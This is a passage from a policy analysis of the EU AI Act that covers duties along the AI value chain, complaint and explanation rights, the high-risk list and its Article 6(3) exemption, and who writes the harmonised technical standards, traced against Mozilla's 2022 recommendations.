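Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services and certain deployers in credit and insurance must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could affect, what harm it could do, and what they will do if harm occurs. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment and requires the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI supervision, to provide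 a questionnaire.

The final law still contains a version of the disclaimer that Mozilla opposed. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, if the original provider "has clearly specified" that others must not change its system into a high-risk one, it has no duty to help a new provider. This condition is easier to meet than the Council's because Article 25(2) does not mention good faith or expected misuse.

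Under the Council's text, the disclaimer would have released a developer from all the requirements for general-purpose systems, but under Article 25(2) it releases the developer only from helping whoever changes the system's purpose. The model duties in Articles 53 to 55 apply whatever the developer writes in its terms. Mozilla did not get its way on the disclaimer, but the law leaves some responsibility with the original developer.

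The 2026 revision made the duty to help more specific and widened the exception. The help now expressly includes sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant. The 2024 exception mentioned only handing over documentation, so a new provider could have argued that a developer with a disclaimer still had to cooperate in other ways. The European Union ruled out that argument by adding cooperation to the exception.

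### Who owes what when software grades essays

Suppose an education company builds an essay grader on another firm's general-purpose model and sells it to a state school. Once all the rules apply, the duties will be divided as follows.

| Organisation | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, explain its capabilities and limits to the education company, publish a summary of the training content; evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks if it is in the top group |
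| Education company | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test accuracy, assess conformity before sale, write instructions, register the grader, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents |
| School | Deployer | Follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge, monitor the results, tell pupils about the system, assess its impact on fundamental rights and register its use |

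Under Article 25(4), the education company and the model developer must also agree in writing on the information and help the company needs. This is a sensible division. If late language learners get poor marks, the school should notice, the company should investigate, and the developer should already have disclosed any known weakness of this kind.

If the school instead skips the education company and has a general-purpose chatbot grade the essays, it probably takes on more duties. According to Schnurr (2026), *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a study for the Brussels think tank CERRE, this use probably counts as a change of intended purpose, which makes the deployer the provider. The school would then have all the duties in the middle row of the table as well as its duties as a deployer. If the chatbot's developer had ruled out high-risk uses, it would not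 have to help the school under Article 25(2).

A head teacher can't write technical documentation for a model whose workings she has never seen. Gahntz had warned against this kind of obligation. The rule does give schools a strong reason to buy a grader from a company that has done the required work. But it deters only schools that know about it, and a teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot may not know that the law treats grading them differently from summarising a story.

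### The state of the duties in 2026

The duties for model developers began to apply on 2 August 2025. Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) described them as rules Mozilla had long advocated to stop large AI companies from passing all due diligence down to smaller developers and deployers. Mozilla published a guide with the AI company Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation to help open-source developers work out which duties and exemptions apply to them.

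Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules for uses like essay grading, including Articles 25 to 27, until December 2027. Until then, a company that builds an essay-grading system can expect documentation from most model developers, but the AI Act does not require the company to show that its system grades accurately. After that date, a provider may keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market beforehand, without new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. A provider that replaces the underlying model may well lose this protection.

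Supervision follows a similar division. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a company builds on its own model or one from its corporate group. National authorities generally supervise the rest. If the education company and the model developer are unrelated, a regulator investigating unfair marks may need information from the developer, which another authority supervises.

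Researchers disagree about how well the chain of responsibility will work. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes a coordinated system of governance in which duties pass from one organisation to the next through compulsory information flows. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, found more confusion among those who have to apply the law. In 15 interviews and a workshop, companies and civil society organisations raised unclear responsibilities, gaps between responsibilities and the transfer of liability to others. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but it suggests that rules that appear coordinated can still leave companies unsure of their responsibilities.

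Schnurr traces much of the uncertainty to Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement on "necessary" information without specifying what that is. The 2026 list of documentation, known failures and test access is part of Article 25(2), so it does not directly settle what a supplier owes under such an agreement. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. Schnurr warns that suppliers who find the duty too vague or too heavy may refuse to serve high-risk uses at all. Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported the series or contributed to it, and Microsoft is a supplier. The concern is still plausible, because a small education company can't build an essay grader if no model developer will sign an agreement with it.

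Longer supply chains make this harder. The education company might build on an assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models, and Microsoft may not have all the information about the models that the company needs. Or the company might rent a model through a cloud service and have no contract with the developer. Schnurr's most difficult case is an AI agent that uses outside websites while it works. If a grading agent looks up facts with a search engine, the results can affect a pupil's mark, yet the search company may not know that its search engine is part of a high-risk system. It is unclear whether Article 25(4) requires a written agreement in such a case. The exemption for free and open-source tools would usually not apply, because free search engines are rarely open source.

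## Complaints, the high-risk list and technical standards

Suppose a warehouse company buys software that rates its workers and dismisses a woman whose rating is low. The rules on the value chain give the vendor and the employer duties towards each other and regulators. The worker is not part of that chain, and the 2021 proposal gave her no formal way to trigger enforcement.

Gahntz wanted to change this with his third recommendation of spring 2022, which tied Mozilla's 2020 pillar of contestability to particular provisions. He wanted affected people to be able to complain to an authority, and organisations to be able to complain on their behalf. He also wanted outsiders to have a say in which uses of AI count as high-risk and how technical standards spell out the requirements, both of which are decided long before any complaint.

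### What the 2021 proposal lacked

The gap exists because the proposal is based on product law. Someone who buys a faulty toaster can return it to the shop, so product safety rules can concentrate on getting dangerous toasters off the market. The warehouse worker can't seek a remedy that way, having bought nothing and having no contract with the vendor.

BEUC's *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), a position paper from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, points out that the Commission's explanatory memorandum promised redress for infringements of fundamental rights, but the draft provided none. Draft Article 7 told the Commission to consider "documented allegations" submitted to national authorities when it updated the high-risk list. The Commission evidently expected to use complaints as evidence, but the draft gave nobody the right to complain.

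BEUC wanted consumers to be able to complain to a national authority, go to court and obtain compensation, and it wanted companies to answer complaints within a short time. EDRi (2021), a network of digital rights groups, had asked for individual and collective redress in its submission to the Commission on 3 August, and AlgorithmWatch had asked for affordable remedies. Mozilla was therefore joining an existing demand, but the demand had better prospects by spring 2022 because the rapporteurs' draft report already contained a complaint procedure. Gahntz welcomed the procedure, noting that complaints had been an important corrective under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He added that regulators would need the resources and expertise to handle them.

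### The right to complain and the right to an explanation

The European Parliament's 2023 position would have given any person or group of people the right to complain about an AI system "relating to him or her". The authority would have had to tell the complainant about the progress and outcome of the complaint. If it did not handle the complaint, or kept silent for three months, the complainant could have taken it to court.

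Article 85 of the final law allows "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to a market surveillance authority (Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024). The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under its own procedures. However, Article 85 sets no deadline, does not require the authority to report back, and creates no special route to court. The wording largely follows the Council's position of December 2022.

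The final text lets people complain without being affected by a system, which makes it better than Parliament's text for a researcher who finds a fault in software that has never been used on her. But a dismissed worker would have been better off under Parliament's text, because she could have insisted on an answer.

Article 86, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reprints alongside Article 85, also gives her a right to an explanation from the deployer, here her employer. A complaint goes to an authority and alleges that someone broke the law, but the employer owes an explanation even if nobody did. The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer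 must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Parliament had wanted the explanation to cover the input data as well. The worker might then have discovered that the software had counted her sick leave as idle time. Gahntz did not ask for a right to an explanation in 2022, but BEUC did. It also wanted people to be able to object to an algorithmic decision and demand that a human step in. The AI Act contains no general right to do either, although the GDPR offers some protection against fully automated decisions.

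Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so for now an authority could do little about an unfair rating. It could act if the software also inferred workers' emotions from their faces, which the Act already bans in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027 either.

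The AI Office has a web form for complaints under Article 85. The form covers only AI systems that the office supervises, including those inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A complaint about the warehouse software would go to a national authority unless the vendor had also developed the underlying model.

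The form does not accept complaints about the duties of model developers under Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build on a model have their own channel for these complaints, but members of the public do not. Complainants must also give their names so that the AI Office can assess their standing, which is odd because Article 85 does not mention standing. An anonymous channel exists, but only for people with a professional connection to the providers it covers.

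### Complaints by organisations

Gahntz wanted consumer organisations and labour unions to be able to complain on behalf of individuals or in the public interest, because a single worker may not know which law applies or may fear a bad reference. He asked lawmakers to make this explicit in the draft report's complaints procedure, but Parliament's text of June 2023 mentioned only natural persons and groups of them. When the Mozilla Foundation welcomed the new right on the day of the vote, it did not mention this gap.

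The final AI Act lets a "legal person" complain, so a union or consumer association can do so in its own name without a mandate from anyone. BEUC had wanted a counterpart to Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets people appoint a non-profit body to complain for them. The Act has no such article, but its absence matters less because these organisations can file complaints themselves.

The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions allows approved organisations to ask a court to stop an illegal practice or order redress for a group of consumers. It applies only to breaches of the laws listed in its annex, and BEUC asked lawmakers to add the AI Act. It argued that few consumers would sue alone because they know so much less than the companies. Parliament included the addition in its position, and Article 110 of the final law adds the Act to the annex.

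This helps customers harmed by a company, such as borrowers whose bank uses an unlawful scoring system. It does not help the warehouse worker, because the directive protects consumers against traders, and she is not her employer's customer. Nor does it help a benefit claimant with a grievance against a welfare agency. Gahntz had named both unions and consumer organisations, but only consumer organisations gained a way to go to court.

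### Objections to wider complaint rights

The official case for a modest complaint right is one sentence in the Act's preamble. *Recital 170*, in the European Commission's online copy, states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights are harmed by the use of AI. This argument has some merit. A labour court can award the dismissed worker compensation or, in some countries, her job back, and a market surveillance authority can do neither. But the court will want to know what went wrong, and an authority that can inspect the vendor's technical documentation is far better placed to find out.

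Lawyers have pointed out that a company could misuse complaints against its competitors, because, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act decoded* observes, a complainant apparently needs no legal interest and does not have to show damage. Such complaints could waste an authority's time, although a competitor may also be the first to notice that a rival has skipped a required test.

Workload is probably the best reason for not promising every complainant a full investigation. Market surveillance authorities exist to find unsafe products, and thousands of individual disputes could crowd out that work. Workload is a weaker reason for leaving out Parliament's proposed duty to inform complainants, since telling people what happened to their complaints takes much less work than investigating them.

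### Adding uses to the high-risk list

A complaint about high-risk duties can succeed only if the system is classified as high-risk. The proposal allowed additions to the high-risk list only within the eight areas of Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement. Gahntz wanted to remove this limit because AI was spreading to new sectors and some risks would become apparent only later. He also asked for a formal way for civil society and others to submit evidence, such as regular calls for evidence or public consultations.

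EDRi and BEUC had both objected to the fixed areas in 2021. BEUC also objected that the test for additions to the list considered harm to health, safety and fundamental rights but ignored economic harm. Its examples of systems that the draft left out included insurance pricing and virtual assistants. Insurance pricing fits into an existing area, access to essential services, and lawmakers added life and health insurance to the list before adopting the Act. A virtual assistant that people consult about their private lives does not obviously fit into any of the eight areas.

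Parliament gave Mozilla almost everything it wanted on updating the high-risk list. Parliament's version of Article 7 would have let the Commission add whole areas to the list. The Commission would have had to hold public consultations, publish the results and, where relevant, consult representatives of the affected groups. Parliament, the AI Office and national authorities could have asked the Commission to reassess a system's classification, and the Commission would have had to publish reasons for its answer.

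Little of this remained after the trilogue. *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission add or modify uses only in "the areas listed in Annex III", and only from December 2027. It does not require a public consultation. To add an area, the EU has to amend the law itself.

Article 112 softens this somewhat by requiring the Commission to review the list every year and to report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the law needs new areas. The AI Office must also develop a "participative" method for assessing risks. That gives outsiders a chance to contribute, but it doesn't provide for the regular calls for evidence that Gahntz had in mind.

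The limit can be defended on constitutional grounds. The EU treaties allow lawmakers to delegate only the non-essential parts of a law to the Commission, and whether to extend the strictest duties to a whole new sector is arguably an essential question. But adding a sector through legislation can be slow, as the AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

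Parliament made the list easier to extend, but it also made it easier for individual systems to avoid being classified as high-risk. The 2021 proposal treated every system for a use in Annex III as high-risk. Parliament's version also required the system to pose a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have notified the national authority and given its reasons, and the authority would have had three months to object. The Mozilla Foundation counted this "weakening of the classification process" among the shortcomings of Parliament's position. The Council had its own exception, for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision.

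The trilogue produced Article 6(3). A system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
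- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, so the vendor of the warehouse software could not use the exemption.

Some exemption makes sense. A program that converts CVs into a uniform format is part of a hiring process but doesn't make any decisions, and requiring the same paperwork for it as for a program that ranks applicants would be excessive. The fourth condition is the most worrying because preparation can shape a decision. A recruiter who reads only a machine-written summary of each application may never learn what the summary left out.

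The final law has more specific grounds for exemption than Parliament's version but a weaker check on their use. The provider has to register the system, but it doesn't have to notify an authority and wait. An authority can overrule the provider later, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules, but by then the system may have been in use for years.

### Who writes the technical standards

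The AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias but does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to supply this detail. Under Article 40, as in the 2021 proposal, a system that follows *harmonised standards* is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The Commission requests these standards and then publishes them in the EU's Official Journal, and no other standards create the presumption. BEUC objected that the presumption reverses the burden of proof. If the warehouse software passed the tests in such a standard, an authority that still thought it unfair would have to show why.

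The EU has long used harmonised standards for machines and toys, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that it had never used them to certify compliance with fundamental rights. While engineers can agree on how much weight a ladder must bear, how often software may misjudge disabled workers is partly a political question. The main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are private organisations in which industry has the most experts.

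Mozilla and BEUC drew somewhat different conclusions from this. Gahntz accepted that the law would rely heavily on standards and wanted it to guarantee a role in setting them for everyone affected, "especially communities that have been historically underrepresented". BEUC also wanted more participation, but its main demand was to confine standards to technical matters and let lawmakers decide which biases to prohibit. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, gives some support to BEUC's view. It concluded that more civil society participation would help but would probably not be enough, though this is an informed judgement based on limited public information and a small number of experts, not a firm finding.

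Parliament's version and the final law both call on those who write the standards to ensure balanced representation and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. Neither gives any group a vote or a budget, and the preamble to the final law says only that balanced representation should "be encouraged".

Article 67 of the law also creates an advisory forum with members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The Commission has to consult the forum before requesting new standards. Parliament's version of the forum would have met at least four times a year and could have issued opinions on its own initiative. The final version has to meet only twice a year and gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the board of national representatives, and the Commission chooses its members.

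The forum also came too late for the first request, which the Commission sent to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act became law. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, the request explicitly required measures to help organisations other than large companies, such as smaller firms, take part.

Those measures have not satisfied everyone. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The complainant wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. These requests are modest, and without that information outsiders can't easily tell whether standard-setting has the balance that Article 40 calls for.

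If the standards don't adequately address fundamental rights, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own specifications after consulting the advisory forum. A system that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows the standards. This gives a public institution a way to correct a standard that tests for the wrong things, but only if the Commission chooses to use it.
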